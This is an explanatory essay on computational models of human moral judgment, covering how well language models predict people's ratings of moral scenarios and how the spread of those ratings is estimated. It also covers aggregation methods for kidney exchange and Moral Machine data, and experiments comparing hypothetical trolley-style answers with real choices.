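A high correlation can also come from an easy set of scenarios. In Schröder and colleagues' 30 original scenarios, people rated 16 acts as good, with averages of at least 2.40, and 14 as bad, with averages of −1.96 or below. A rule that scored every good act 1 and every bad act −1 would correlate with people's averages at 0.99, just as GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people was only 0.56 within the 14 bad acts and −0.09 within the 16 good ones. Its ratings separated helping from harming but gave almost no information about which good deeds people admired most. They were also more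 extreme than people's for 29 of the 30 acts, by 0.9 points on average.

### Were the altered scenarios just confusing?

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) answer the critics in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They point out that some of the altered scenarios hardly make sense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or closing a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and that people have no settled views about them. People rated the altered scenarios as more confusing than the originals (an average of 2.70 compared with 1.45) and disagreed more about them (a standard deviation of 1.66 compared with 1.30).

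They then tested four language models on these scenarios. The models' predictions were off by 1.08 points more for the altered versions than for the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario reduced this gap to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as before the adjustments. Disagreement can also be a sign that a scenario is morally difficult, and Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that language models may do worse on some scenarios because they are difficult. Confusion is a good explanation for the kitten and the mosquito but a poor one for the prisoners, because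 "rightfully convicted" is clear and people changed their ratings accordingly.

Their more impressive evidence comes from rewriting 72 of the scenarios from 2023 to vary how much the act helped or harmed someone, how vulnerable that person was and whether the agent acted intentionally. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, rated the old and new versions. The new versions were unlikely to be in any training data, yet the four language models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the old versions. The models' average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

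| Language model | Correlation, old | Correlation, new | Squared error, old | Squared error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

On the old scenarios, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B had a much smaller error. On the new scenarios, Qwen's typical error was about 0.8 points (the square root of 0.61), compared with just over 1 point for GPT-5. Dillion and colleagues also split their human participants into random halves and found that the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points. This difference was statistically significant in every split, so a significant gap between a language model and people doesn't by itself show that the model predicts badly. But the language models' errors were considerably larger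 than 0.23 points.

The two groups may both be right, because they tested different things. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all the words and changed the meaning, so a model that reacted to familiar wording would give the wrong rating. Dillion and colleagues changed the wording along with the meaning, which makes it easier for a language model to respond to the new situation. Their results suggest that these models can often predict average judgments of ordinary new stories, but do not show that a model's ratings would change correctly when one crucial word changes in an otherwise familiar story. A fairer test of that would use pairs like "shame" and "shave", where both versions make sense, and report the results for each model separately.

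### Predicting how people disagree

An average rating of 0 may mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the people are appalled and half are delighted. Many researchers have tried to estimate the spread of people's answers by asking a language model the same question hundreds of times and treating the replies as a sample of people, but the replies are usually too similar. In an early attempt to use a language model in place of participants, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) reran 14 social-science studies with text-davinci-003 (*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*). They could analyse only eight, and the model reproduced three of the eight original results.

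There is no good reason to expect the variation in a model's repeated replies to match human disagreement. That variation depends partly on the temperature, which the researcher chooses, and on how sharply further training has concentrated the model on one preferred answer. Neither factor depends on how many people disapprove of an act such as reading a friend's diary.

Dillion and colleagues therefore asked language models to estimate the spread of people's ratings directly. In one version, the model estimated what proportion of people would choose each of the nine ratings. In another, it estimated the mean and standard deviation, and the researchers used these to draw a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.

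To compare a prediction with people's answers, they used several measures. The total variation distance is the smallest share of the predicted answers that would have to change to match the real ones:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |predicted share − actual share|

Suppose half of the people answer −3 and half answer 1. A prediction that everybody answers −1 gets the average exactly right, but its total variation distance is 1, the worst possible, because nobody gave that answer. The earth mover's distance also counts how far the answers would have to move to match the prediction. Here every answer would have to move two points, so the distance is 2. A prediction that half answer −2 and half answer 0 would also have a total variation distance of 1, but an earth mover's distance of only 1.

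When GPT-5 gave its own rating 500 times, the total variation distance between its ratings and people's answers averaged 0.54. When it instead stated the proportions of each answer, the distance halved to 0.27. But stating proportions did not bring every language model closer to people's answers, as measured by earth mover's distance.

| Language model | 500 repeated ratings | Stated proportions | Estimated mean and standard deviation |
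|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1.16 | 1.92 | 1.02 |

Stating proportions gave worse results than repeated ratings for GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B, and Qwen-3-32B produced usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Averaged over the four language models, the distance was 1.32 for stated proportions and 1.22 for repeated ratings. Estimating only the mean and standard deviation was safer, but for Qwen-3-32B this did no better than repeated ratings on the scenarios where the model gave usable answers to every method.

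The comparison is also a little unfair to repeated sampling. For repeated sampling, the researchers asked the language model for its own rating, while for the other methods they asked it to predict people's answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking a more relevant question. Dillion and colleagues avoided this problem in a second dataset, from an international survey about family and gender roles, by telling GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to answer as a randomly selected participant. The total variation distance for all countries combined was still 0.52 with 500 repetitions, compared with 0.13 when the model stated the proportions.

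Language models can partly predict where people will disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings correlated with the actual values at 0.53, and its estimates of how confusing each scenario was correlated with people's ratings at 0.81. But its confidence in its own moral rating was almost unrelated to how far that rating was from people's average (−0.02). GPT-4o-mini's ratings were somewhat further off when it reported more confidence, so researchers can't rely on either model's reported confidence to identify its errors.

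### Kidneys without hesitation

Dickerson and colleagues tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on choices between kidney patients that people had made in earlier studies. They gave each model 14 of these choices, 60 times each, in which the patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient 17.3 per cent of the time, while the models with results in the published comparison departed from their own usual choice only 0.24 to 6.19 per cent of the time.

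This decisiveness need not reduce accuracy, because always picking the more popular patient would achieve the highest accuracy possible against the crowd's choices, which is 82.7 per cent here. It does harm only when researchers score probabilities, or when someone relies on the model to find out whether a question is controversial. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered that option. However, Dickerson and colleagues measured decisiveness by repeated sampling, so the models might have described the disagreement better if asked what share of people would choose each patient.

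The language models did not always choose the same patient as most people either. Like most people, they generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, favoured patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking habits differed too. These 14 comparisons come from *Indecision Modeling*, published in 2020, so the language models could have seen them in training, but if so, they evidently did not learn from them how much weight people give to dependents.

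### Does training on human choices help?

Dickerson and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions brought the language models' choices closer to people's. It also made them express indecision more often, though not in quite the same cases as people.

Marcel Binz and colleagues went much further with Centaur, which they released in 2025. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.1 70b on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments. They claimed that Centaur could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

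Schröder and colleagues tested this claim with their 30 pairs of scenarios. Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the originals and 0.61 on the altered versions. The figures for Llama without the extra training were 0.99 and 0.64. Both models handled the changes of meaning better than the OpenAI models did, but their average ratings shifted by only 1.25 points (Centaur) and 1.18 points (Llama), compared with 2.20 for people. Centaur's extra training on human responses made no visible difference on these scenarios. That counts against the word "any" in the claim, but it doesn't show that the training was useless for experiments more like those Centaur was trained on.

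Other critics doubt that Centaur explains anything, even where it predicts well. Bowers and colleagues argue that its developers did not give it difficult tests, that it lacks the limits of human cognition and so can behave in ways no person would, and that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from it. The lack of human limits matters for moral judgment too, because a program that never tires or loses track of a long story may be a poor model of people who do.

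### Predicting answers that were not yet public

The most reliable way to rule out contamination is to test a language model on answers published after its training ended. This was possible with the international survey because its integrated results came out in August 2025, after the training data for GPT-4.1 and a newer Llama model had been collected. Across 36 questions put to people in 32 countries, the correlation between estimates of each country's average answers and the real averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for the Llama model.

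These figures are far below the 0.97 for American moral scenarios, but contamination is only one possible reason. Questions about family roles don't divide neatly into good and bad deeds, and the language models had to predict differences between countries as well as between questions. GPT-4.1's mean squared error ranged from 0.25 for the United States to 0.84 for Japan. Even this test may be partly contaminated, because it was the survey's fifth round on the subject and the training data may have included answers from earlier rounds.

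Language models have shown a similar bias when asked about countries directly. In *AI Cares about Individual Rights in the West*, an article in Arabic, Zewail and Figueroa had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o fill in a moral foundations questionnaire as an average citizen of each of 48 countries. Compared with the answers of more than 90,000 people, the models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of many other countries, including Morocco and Nigeria. They caution that newer models, or ones trained in other languages, may not have the same bias.

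That caution applies to most of these results. GPT-5, the newest language model in Dillion and colleagues' tests, dates from August 2025, and its squared error on the newly written scenarios was less than half of GPT-3.5's. The best-known failures reported by Schröder and colleagues come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are older and weaker. Later language models may well account for the fact that the prisoners were rightfully convicted. Researchers will need new pairs of scenarios to test this, because these 30 are now public as well.

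## Should the model describe one person or a population?

Most tests of language models compare the model's ratings with a group's average, which may not describe anyone in the group. If half of a group chooses patient A over patient B with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, the group chooses A half the time, so a model of the population predicts 0.5. It would predict the same for a group in which everyone was undecided, although nobody in this group is. Asking more people wouldn't distinguish the two groups, because it would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

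A hospital that wants to know how the public is split on the question can use the 0.5 directly. A program that has to predict one person's choice needs a model of that person and enough answers to fit it.

### Borrowing from other people's answers

Few people answer enough questions for a model to estimate their weights from their answers alone. The 13 answers from a session on the Moral Machine website are too few to determine a person's weights on 18 features. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which also uses other people's answers to estimate each person's weights.

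The 18 features include being young, female, a doctor, a passenger and an illegal crosser, and one character can have several of them. Each person has their own weight on every feature and chooses by the logistic rule. The hierarchical part is an assumption about where a person's weights come from:

person's weights ~ Normal(group's average weights, Σ)

In this model, people's weights follow a bell curve around the group's averages. The covariance matrix, Σ, describes how much people differ in the weight they give each feature and which weights tend to go together. The computer estimates the averages, the covariances and each person's weights at the same time.

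For a single weight, the result is roughly a compromise between the group's average and the estimate from the person's own answers:

estimate = (b × own estimate + e × group average) / (b + e)

Here b is the variance of the weight between people and e is the variance of the error in the person's own estimate. Suppose the group's average weight for saving a child is 1, b is 0.25, and one visitor's eight answers give an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1. The model's estimate for this visitor is (0.75 + 1) / 1.25, or 1.4, because eight answers are weak evidence that the visitor is so unusual. With ten times as many answers, e would fall to about 0.1 and the model's estimate would rise to 2.4.

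The covariances let the model use an answer about one feature to estimate the weight on another. If people who care more about pregnant women also tend to care more about infants, with a correlation of 0.8, then a visitor whose weight on pregnancy is one standard deviation above average probably has a weight on infancy about 0.8 standard deviations above average. The model can make this estimate before the visitor has seen a dilemma with an infant in it.

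To test the hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues took groups of 4 to 128 visitors, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. One gave everybody the same values for the 20 kinds of character, another gave everybody the same weights on the abstract features, and the last fitted each person separately. Adding people to the group made the hierarchical model and both shared models more accurate, but not the separate models, which use no information from other people. Kim and colleagues think the hierarchical model predicted better than the shared models because it gave each person their own weights, and better than the separate models because it also learned from the group.

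The 1,727 American visitors took longer over dilemmas for which the model's probability of either choice was close to 0.5. The model had not used response times, so this is some independent evidence that it identified the choices people found hard.

### When values don't follow a bell curve

The bell curve poorly describes the group that splits between 0.95 and 0.05. A bell curve with the same average log-odds and the same spread would put 29 per cent of the group between 0.25 and 0.75, where there is nobody. When a person has given only a few answers, the model moves its estimate for that person towards this empty range.

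Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested a different departure from the bell curve. They simulated six populations that answered car dilemmas by the logistic rule. The weights followed a bell curve in one population and were increasingly skewed in the other five, but all six had the same averages and covariances. The hierarchical model received the true averages and covariances, which no researcher would know in practice. A neural network learned from up to 2,000 other simulated people and had no information about the person whose answers it was predicting.

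The network was more accurate than the hierarchical model when the weights were skewed. Briefly retraining the network on eight of a person's own answers made no significant difference. But the hierarchical model beat separately fitted personal models, which make no assumption about the group, in every population, even where its own assumption about the group was wrong.

A model with no personal information could win when the distribution of answers is strongly skewed. Even with the same variance, most people are then close together and a few are far away, so knowing the group helps predict a typical member's answer. When the group is split into two opposed camps, as in the example above, no network could beat 50 per cent without knowing who was answering. Wiedeman and colleagues themselves expect personal answers to matter more in groups whose members differ more.

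### Averaging the models of 1.3 million people

Even with a good model of every person, a car or a hospital still needs one decision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a procedure with four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of options.
2. Fit a separate weighted sum to each voter's answers.
3. Average the voters' weights to get a single summary model.
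4. When a dilemma comes up, work out from the summary model how the voters would rank the options, and hold a vote.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for summary models of this kind, most common voting rules would accept the option with the highest score. The program can therefore pick that option without holding the vote, which makes it fast enough for a car that is about to crash.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" used about 18 million Moral Machine comparisons by 1.3 million voters to build a personal model of each voter and a summary model of the whole group. In tests on 3,000 dilemmas, the summary model's choice matched the result of a simulated vote among the personal models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten.

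These figures show that averaging the weights loses little compared with polling the personal models, but not that the personal models described the voters accurately. Each model had 23 weights, estimated from only about 14 comparisons by its voter. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few comparisons and suggest the hierarchical model as a remedy.

### When majority choices run in a circle

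Averaging the weights also avoids a problem that can arise when people vote on pairs of options. Suppose three people's models give three kidney patients these scores:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Joel | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sam | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Mara and Sam prefer patient A to patient B, Mara and Joel prefer B to C, and Joel and Sam prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Counting wins doesn't break the tie, since each patient beats one other. If a hospital compared two patients at a time and kept the winner, the kidney would go to whichever patient entered the comparison last.

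Averaging always produces a ranking, because it gives each patient a single number. Here the ranking is A, then B, then C. It puts A above C even though two of the three people prefer C, because Mara favours A by 5 points, while Joel and Sam each favour C by only 1.

Mara's 5 points may not deserve so much influence, because larger weights can simply mean more consistent answers. She may care no more about the outcome than Joel does. Averaging unadjusted weights therefore gives consistent people more influence, which may or may not be desirable. Rescaling everybody's weights to the same overall size would remove this advantage, but it would also remove any real differences in how much people care.

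### What happens to a minority?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that averaging treats minorities badly even when everybody's weights have the same overall size. If 70 per cent of people care only about life-years and 30 per cent care only about dependents, the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The two groups disagree when one patient would gain more life-years and the other has more dependents. The averaged model then gives the minority's answer only if the difference in dependents is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times the difference in life-years, measured in comparable units.

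Feffer and colleagues assume that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. Under that assumption, the minority wins 26 per cent of the disputes, slightly less than its 30 per cent share of the population. It wins far fewer if the two groups are further apart. When they agree on only one pair of options in six, it wins about 13 per cent of the disputes, and when their weights are exact opposites it wins none.

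People may also misreport their weights if they know how the system works. In the example, the majority could claim a weight of 0.90 on life-years and −0.43 on dependents. The negative weight cancels the minority's weight on dependents, so the average depends on life-years alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that when neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. This is an extreme case, because the members of each group are identical and report weights directly. Coordinating false answers to hundreds of separate comparisons would be harder.

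One alternative is to pick a person at random for each case and use that person's model to decide it. The minority would then win 30 per cent of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. But two identical cases could end differently only because of the draw, which would be hard to explain to the patient who lost.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

The kidney-exchange study by Freedman and colleagues skipped the personal models and pooled everybody's answers from the start. They first asked 100 people which facts about patients should count, and kept the three most popular categories: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. These became the eight profiles in the main survey, and the researchers used the answers to give each profile a score, p, with the Bradley–Terry model:

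P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logistic rule again, with the natural logarithm of p as the value. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness got a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second 81 per cent of the time, or 1 / (1 + 0.236). The lowest score, 0.003, went to a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission.

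The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. Among the solutions with the most transplants, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score, so it never gives up a transplant to help a preferred patient. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of patients got a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. With the scores, however, patients with the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own blood type or their donor's, since the others usually got a kidney anyway.

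Pooling turns a disagreement into a fixed rule. If two solutions differ only in whether a kidney goes to a patient with cancer or one without, the algorithm always gives it to the patient without cancer, although the model predicts that about a fifth of answers would favour the patient with cancer.

Freedman, who led the study, later tried to preserve this disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) fits a bell curve of possible weights to the same answers, much as the hierarchical model does. Whenever a patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the program draws new weights from the curve and uses them to decide which patients should have priority for that donor's kidney. This comes close to letting a random member of the public decide.

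To compare the methods, Freedman used the weights drawn for each donor to rank patients from 1 (best) to 8, then checked the rank of the patient who received that donor's kidney. The median of the average rank was 3.24 with the varying weights, 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 when the algorithm ignored preferences. All three matched about the same share of patients. But the comparison favours the new method, because it judges every algorithm by the randomly drawn weights, which only the new one used to choose matches. It would be fairer to ask real people which set of matches they preferred.

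### How many answers does a personal model need?

Personal models can describe everyone, including minorities that a pooled model might misdescribe, but they need many more answers from each person. Noothigattu and colleagues' simulations give some idea of how many. They fitted personal models to 20 simulated voters and checked how often the resulting group choice among five options matched the one implied by the voters' true weights. With ten features, it matched 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6 and 88.2 per cent. They also mention a project on distributing donated food, in which many participants made up to 100 comparisons and the personal models predicted choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

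The best recent measurement of how much a person's own ratings improve predictions comes from matters of taste. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, predicted people's ratings with and without a sample of their earlier ones. For the attractiveness of faces, adding 20 personal ratings raised the correlation between the predictions and the person's other ratings from 0.590 to 0.622. For artworks, the correlation rose by 0.092 with 20 ratings and by 0.123 with 100, so the first 20 gave most of the improvement.

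Higashi also distinguished between people who give the same considerations different emphasis and people who value opposite things. Differences in emphasis were enough to explain ratings of faces. For artworks, 28 per cent of raters leaned against the population's preference between figurative and abstract works, although this share was much smaller when different people rated the same works. A pooled model gets the direction right for people who differ only in emphasis and errs mainly on close trade-offs, but it can be wrong about nearly everything for people who value the opposite.

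Kidney choices are probably more like faces in this respect, since hardly anyone would count extra life-years against a patient. But people may also differ in direction on whether cars should spare pedestrians who cross illegally. Some may think the rule-breaker should bear the risk, and others that pedestrians come first.

A few of a person's own answers may barely improve predictions of that person's judgments. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes models that use examples from a particular evaluator to predict how that evaluator will judge harmlessness. With one example, the predictions were right 44.3 per cent of the time, no better than with an example from somebody else (44.5 per cent). With eight, they were right 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent with other people's examples.

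On items where at least two of three evaluators agreed, the majority's label matched an individual's own label 79.8 per cent of the time, while the personal predictions matched it only 49.0 per cent. This comparison favours the majority because the individual's own label counts towards it. The majority's label has to match at least two of the three labels on every item, so it could hardly have scored below 67 per cent. A more informative baseline, always guessing the label a person used most often, was right 50.2 per cent of the time, slightly more than the personal predictions.

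Neither study used moral dilemmas. The closest evidence on moral judgment is still Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, in which personal models outperformed a pooled one. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project that would use people's decisions in hundreds of dilemmas to model both the moral reasoning they share and what is particular to each person.

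## Do stated judgments predict what people do?

A model fitted to one person's answers to 100 hypothetical kidney allocation choices predicts that person's next answer in the same survey. The same person might choose differently on a real allocation committee. The survey leaves out the real stakes, emotion, time pressure and onlookers, so the model has no weights for them.

The survey answers may still help. Let v be the value that a survey model gives to an act, such as redirecting a trolley. A simple model of conduct would then be

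P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × v + c × x)))

Here *x* is something that matters only in the real situation, such as money the person could keep, and *c* is its weight. *a* raises or lowers everybody's readiness to act, and *b* measures how strongly the survey value carries over into behaviour. A researcher can correct the model after watching a few real choices if people's behaviour differs from their answers only through *a*. If *b* is zero, the answers don't help predict who will act. Comparing one group's answers with another group's behaviour can reveal a change in *a*, but measuring *b* requires answers and behaviour from the same people.

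### Money or somebody else's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, the volunteers chose how much to pay to spare a stranger an electric shock. Paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at full strength. The volunteers had met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock, and after each choice they watched the stranger's hand on video. The stranger was working with the researchers, who had recorded the videos earlier. At the end, a random multiplier could increase the money the volunteers had kept to as much as £200.

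Participants who could make money by hurting someone in a real situation kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 per cent expected the opposite, that participants would be less willing to hurt someone for money when the situation was real.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers asked. The written version offered a choice between spending the whole £20 to stop every shock and keeping it all. The average amount kept, £1.53, and the standard deviation, £5.43, are what would result if 24 people gave up everything and two kept everything. The volunteers with real money could compromise, for instance by paying 40p each time, and someone who would pay £20 rather than nothing might well choose to pay part of it if they could.

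A second study supports this suspicion. Three more groups imagined the choice in increasing detail. One read a longer description, one worked through the 20 trials on a computer, and one also met the stranger and felt the sample shock, though the money and shocks at stake were still imaginary. The amount kept rose at each step, and the last group kept about as much as the volunteers with real money. That group had only 15 members, so the study could have missed a difference of £3. But imaginary stakes can't be the main reason for a gap of £11 if people with imaginary stakes behaved almost like people with real ones.

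### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, 2018) compared people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas with their own behaviour. First, 192 students rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in each of ten dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 5. A week or two later, each student came to a laboratory where a cage of five mice and a cage with one mouse were wired to a shock machine. The experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students only read about the cages and said whether they would press the button.

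In the laboratory, 84 per cent pressed it, while 66 per cent of the readers said they would. This difference corresponds to an increase of about 1 in the formula's a. It also goes against Greene's theory, which predicts that the stronger emotions of a real dilemma should make people more reluctant to cause harm.

The students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what the readers said they would do. Each extra point of approval multiplied the odds of a yes by 2.14, which would raise a probability of 66 per cent to 81 per cent. For the real choice, the multiplier was only 1.35 and was not statistically significant. It would raise a probability of 84 per cent to 88 per cent. Psychopathic traits, empathy and enjoyment of hard thinking all correlated with the ratings, but they did not predict the real choice either. Students whose ratings were more approving of sacrifices pressed the button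 sooner, however, and felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

Bostyn concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Critics replied that finding a significant link in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the links differ, and when they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn (2019) accepts this point but answers that the second group was too small for such a test, and that the laboratory group was large enough to reveal a link as strong as the readers'. But the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the multiplier of 1.35, so the experiment is compatible with both no link and one as strong as the readers'. There was also little room to improve predictions, because guessing that everybody would press the button would have been right 84 per cent of the time.

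Another worry is that the students did not believe in the shocks. Afterwards, they said they had been 55 per cent certain, on average, that no mouse would get a shock. Hindsight may have raised this figure, because by then the timer had run out and nothing had happened. Most also reported strong discomfort, and excluding the 12 students who had been completely certain did not change the results.

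### Shocks to people and losses of money

Later experiments with human recipients did find a link between stated judgments and behaviour. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants, in which two people would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. This time the shocks were real. According to the report, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection very modest. An earlier version with 438 participants, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), also reported a link.

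Some participants had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder, while others could act from a distance. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. This is surprising because support for the sacrifice drops sharply in the footbridge dilemma, though pressing a button on someone's shoulder is very different from pushing a man to his death.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn says that knowing the first decision "told us nothing" about the second. Two-thirds of people could repeat their choice even if the first decision didn't predict the second, provided one option was popular both times. For example, if 79 per cent redirect the shock each time, whatever they did before, about a third will switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33).

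One participant who switched explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." This is how the priority for proportionality works in Flanigan and Si's example of the two junctions, where the right choice at one depends on who suffered at the other. A model that uses only the number of people on each side would treat such switches as noise. To predict them, it also needs data on who has already had a shock.

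Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether people's answers to hypothetical trolley dilemmas predict their choices when real money is at stake. The 301 participants had answered six hypothetical dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new study, they faced 15 dilemmas in which the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses, and a random draw determined which participant's choice in which dilemma would count. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the old dilemmas were more likely to minimise lost bonuses in the new ones (p = 0.003, preregistered one-sided test). There was weaker evidence that people who had earlier let more people die than necessary would let more bonuses be lost (p = 0.035).

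A link that lasts four years is impressive, but destroying a dollar is much easier than hurting someone. About 87 per cent of participants chose the smaller loss in every dilemma with money on both tracks. Dickinson also found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were less likely to minimise deaths consistently in the hypothetical dilemmas but more likely to minimise losses when real bonuses were at stake. A model that had learned the effect of reflection from the hypothetical answers would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the choices about real money.

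The kind of harm may also matter. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they had compared imagined and real trolley choices before the mice experiment. In one of their studies, participants' decisions affected how many donated meals reached children. Bostyn suggests that the two teams' results may differ because taking away a benefit is different from inflicting pain.

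### Driving in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers add urgency and a lifelike view without hurting anybody. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put participants in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Obstacles came out of the fog, usually one in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The driver had either one or four seconds to choose a lane. The 17 obstacles ranged from objects and animals to people and groups.

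The researchers' main model gives each obstacle a single value and applies the logistic rule to the difference between the two values, with small adjustments for the lanes. They compared it with a model that has a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs and one that has a single value for each category, such as animals. The table shows the models' accuracy on held-out choices.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Four seconds | One second |
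|---|---|---|---|
| Number for each pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Value for each category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

A single scale of value therefore predicted these choices very well. But the seven-number model did almost as well, so most of the accuracy came from knowing that drivers spare people before animals and animals before objects. The experiment could also easily have missed exceptions to the scale, because each pair came up only about six times at each speed. For example, with four seconds to choose, the scale predicted a 42 per cent chance that a driver would hit a man rather than a woman, but drivers did so in four cases out of five. Sütfeld and colleagues excluded three people who mostly did the opposite of what the model predicted, which would have raised its accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

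Time pressure mainly made drivers less reliable. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle, presumably by mistake, in 2.8 per cent of trials with four seconds to choose and 12 per cent with one second. If such mistakes were equally common in the other trials, even perfect knowledge of drivers' intentions would predict only 88 per cent of their choices under the one-second limit. The range of estimated values also shrank by about half, another sign of less consistent choices.

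Sütfeld and colleagues take this as an argument for letting software decide in an emergency. It also shows why an accurate model of what people do isn't always the right one to build. A manufacturer might want a car to use the values that drivers showed when they had four seconds to decide, but nobody would want it to hit a pedestrian by mistake as often as a hurried driver does.

Time pressure can also change which option people prefer. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with eight seconds to answer accepted fewer sacrifices in footbridge-like dilemmas than people who had to think for three minutes. They also report that in *Virtual Morality*, about 10 per cent of people chose to push the man off the footbridge in a written version, but up to 70 per cent did in virtual reality. The difference is in the same direction as in the mice experiment. However, people in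 a headset know that the man isn't real, and some may push him just to see what happens.

### Two readings of the gap

One reading is that hypothetical dilemmas are poor instruments. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes a 2014 argument by Bauman and colleagues that these dilemmas lack three kinds of realism: participants don't take them seriously, the situations are unlike everyday life, and the dilemmas may not set off the mental processes that people use in real ones. They argue that the answers therefore have low external validity, meaning that they don't generalise beyond the study. FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study supports part of this criticism, since people's imagined choices came closer to real ones as the description became richer. This also suggests that researchers could improve hypothetical dilemmas by describing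 them more richly, without using real shocks.

Defenders of the dilemmas answer that the dilemmas measure judgment, which is worth studying whether or not people act on it. Bialek (2019) rejects the idea that such dilemmas teach us little. Few people ever face a trolley-like decision, but many of us judge those who do, such as a general who orders an airstrike. Plunkett and Greene add that researchers designed trolley dilemmas to find out why the same people respond differently to the switch and footbridge cases, not to sort people into types. A dilemma can be useful for that purpose even if it can't predict who will press a button.

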